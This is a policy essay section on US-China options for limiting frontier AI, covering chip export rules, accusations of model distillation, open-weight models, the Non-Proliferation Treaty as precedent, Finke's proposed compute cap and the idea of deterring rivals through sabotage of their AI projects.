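In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which China still could not buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials hoped limited sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips without giving up the American lead. Beijing seems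 to have worried about this outcome. Chinese officials reportedly told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

Beijing had reason to be cautious, because Washington can't promise that it will keep supplying chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department published a rule aimed at stopping Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that would give companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also need one for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia,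 Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting rules.

Chips would be an obvious thing to offer China in return for a limit on AI, since Chinese negotiators have asked for relief from export controls since 2024. But chips are the concession Washington most fears China would use against it. Selling them only to data centres that inspectors could visit might reduce that fear.

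### Copied models

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of using *distillation* to copy abilities from American AI models that the companies could not otherwise match. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly do this with their own models, but American companies forbid rivals to do it with theirs. Kratsios, the White House adviser who rejects any "globalist scheme of control", made the accusation in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

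In September the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from the leading American models since at least late 2024, in part by sending requests through many routes and sharing bulk subscriptions among teams. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and described the activity as "likely with Chinese government awareness", AP reported. The next day Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, credited China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength" and called for more cooperation.

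A government that knows about copying has not necessarily ordered it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale of the copying that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy, but the scale would look much the same if four companies were trying to save money. A treaty would have to settle whether a government is responsible for actions by its companies that it knows about. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking addressed that question only with the words "knowingly support".

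On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, copying threatens American profits more than American leadership. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower learns less from the leader as it catches up, which partly supports Bessent's claim. But the follower also does its own research and eventually overtakes a leader that stands still.

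Just Security argues that the government should focus on keeping copied abilities from China's army and intelligence services. Kratsios also complained that copying can remove guardrails, although the ones he mentioned keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Copying could also remove safeguards against helping with weapons. Beijing has reason to dislike that too, since a criminal could use such a model against a Chinese hospital. Neither the advisory nor Mao's reply proposed a common rule on the loss of these safeguards.

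### Lewis's conditions

James Lewis doubts that AI changes much about biological weapons, and he also doubts that states are ready for a treaty on AI. He argues that they must see the same threat, all agree to deal with it, and keep the number of participants small. American and Soviet leaders saw the same threat because they remembered the Second World War and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. Lewis thinks China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without a pause. He would keep the talks out of the United Nations and would not treat companies as the equals of governments.

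He wrote this in August 2026, a few weeks before the United States and China agreed to regular talks. They have since moved slightly towards meeting his second condition by agreeing to discuss the danger, but they have not agreed to limit anything.

Lewis also warns that China may negotiate in order to hamper American progress. He says that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. China would give up just as little under its proposed ban on a kind of autonomous weapon that probably no army has. An equivalent proposal for AI might cap training compute just above what Chinese companies could afford, which would limit only American companies. Washington could do something similar by proposing that both countries freeze their AI at present levels while the United States is ahead. In either case, the other side should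 ask what the proposer would have to give up in the first year.

His advice to limit the number of participants is sound for bargaining, but it excludes most of the people who could cause the harm.

### Models that anyone can run

Some of those people only need to download a model, because developers of *open-weight models* publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and alter. Governments can forbid new releases, but they can't recall the copies that people already have.

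Developers sometimes take precautions that no treaty requires. The developers of the AI models that designed new phages left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. But once such a model is public, anyone with the missing data and enough computing power can train it on that data, and nothing obliges other developers to take the same precaution.

Catalini and colleagues defend open weights. They point out that determined attackers can already trick closed models into helping them, and that publishing weights lets researchers everywhere look for flaws and build defences. They accept that publication may make the worst misuse worse, but expect the many well-meaning users to outweigh the few malicious ones. This argument is good for fraud or ordinary hacking, where defenders can learn from each attack, but much weaker for a virus that spreads between people, where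 a single successful attack could start an epidemic.

A joint ban on publishing dangerous models would also require China to give up more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. American companies would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of a slowdown similarly suspect that government limits would mainly protect the leading firms.

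Smaller states and armed groups could obtain AI in other ways too. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wars spread practical skills that no published model contains. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The cartels learned human skills, but fighters could pass on experience with AI weapons in the same way. A government losing a war may also deploy AI it can't fully control, because waiting seems more dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues call this last path plausible but speculative, since it depends on smaller states getting very capable systems.

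Washington and Beijing could reduce these dangers by limiting what they supply. But each arms its friends and would hesitate to cut them off unless it was sure the other would do the same.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep third parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the two superpowers, Britain, France and China) keep them. The other members promise not to acquire any and to accept international inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

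Concern about relative gains did not keep the superpowers from agreeing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it put neither at a disadvantage to the other. Both wanted few other states to have the bomb. The way the treaty was negotiated also meets Lewis's objection to large negotiations, since two governments did most of the drafting and about 190 states eventually joined.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves part of the credit for how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. American and Soviet protection of allies also gave many countries less reason to build their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, blaming American hostility, but many members do not recognise that withdrawal.

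Many countries resent the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognised nuclear states have not kept their promise to disarm, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. In 2017 frustrated governments wrote a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It has 95 signatories, none of them a nuclear power (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

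An AI version would let the United States and China keep the most capable systems and jointly deny them to everyone else. Other countries would probably resent this more than the nuclear arrangement, because most want AI for medicine, business and government, whereas few expected to have nuclear weapons. China would also damage its standing with poorer countries, since it presents itself as the champion of AI that is "open, inclusive, universally beneficial", in Mao's words.

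Washington is already pressing third countries on its own. Its November rule threatens penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Pressure can evidently work on a small state, but a rule backed by both Washington and Beijing would leave such a state fewer alternatives and be less open to the charge that it served only one of them.

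### How an agreement would end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit would end. Finke considers a five-year cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

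A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke intends this for a case where a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to rival the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. He would leave out the clause if no outsider could catch up.

The United States has cited threats from third parties as a reason for leaving a treaty before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President Bush justified the American withdrawal in 2002 by saying that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

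Finke's terms give the less worried side an advantage. If the members disagree after five years and can't agree on an extension, the cap ends, so a government that wants to race can end it by refusing every proposal. Making the cap continue by default would prevent this, but then a government that was frightened, or content with the status quo, could keep it in place for ever.

A fixed end date also weakens the threat to stop cooperating. In the final year, a cheat has no later cooperation to lose. Both sides know this, so the threat also fails in the year before, and so on back to the start. The possible extension helps, because nobody can be sure which year is the last. Gan's model also gives some reassurance, since a secret programme that starts late in a pause has no time to overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule. Finke worries more about developers who expect no renewal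 and spend the last years preparing to race.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of enforcement that needs neither a treaty nor repeated dealings between the states. If a state saw that its rival was about to dominate the world through AI, it would sabotage the project. It might hack the rival's training run or, if that failed, attack the data centre. A rival that expected this would not try to gain such dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists to some extent.

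Sabotage would punish a state that cheats before it gained its lead. Suppose that cheating gets the state 4 if the sabotage fails and 1 if it succeeds, while restraint gets it 3. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, cheating brings 4 − 3*s* on average, so it is no better than restraint once *s* reaches one third. If a decisive lead were worth 10 instead of 4, *s* would have to reach 78 per cent. The threat of sabotage must therefore be most reliable when the lead would be decisive, which is the case that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang care about.

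Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat deterrence and cooperation as complementary. Deterrence could give researchers more time to make AI safe, and cooperation would help them make more progress in that time. But the paper notes that technical advances can make deterrence temporary. A developer could spread its training over many sites or bury its data centres, and a victim of an attack might rebuild within months.

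The threat is also hard to make credible. Secret access to a rival's network loses its value once the rival learns of it, so a government can't prove that its sabotage would work. The ability to bomb a data centre is easier to demonstrate, but using it would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A president might well be unwilling to order the strike, and the rival could gamble on that.

The more a government cares about relative gains, the more it will be tempted to sabotage AI projects that pose no danger. A Chinese official who wanted American companies to fall behind could always justify sabotage by saying he feared a superintelligence. American officials could say the same about Chinese projects, and a victim would have no way to tell a justified attack from an opportunistic one.

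Finke mentions a gentler version, in which the members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI chips and can stop the chips by withholding a key. This would not require bombing, and the rules could state in advance when a member could withhold its key. The equipment does not yet exist on the scale required, and he assumes that an agreement would have to do without it. Governments would also have to accept a foreign off switch in their own computers. Pakistani officials suspected that American nuclear locks contained such a switch. In a crisis over Taiwan, either government could withhold its key, which might shut down the other country's hospitals and banks as well as its laboratories.
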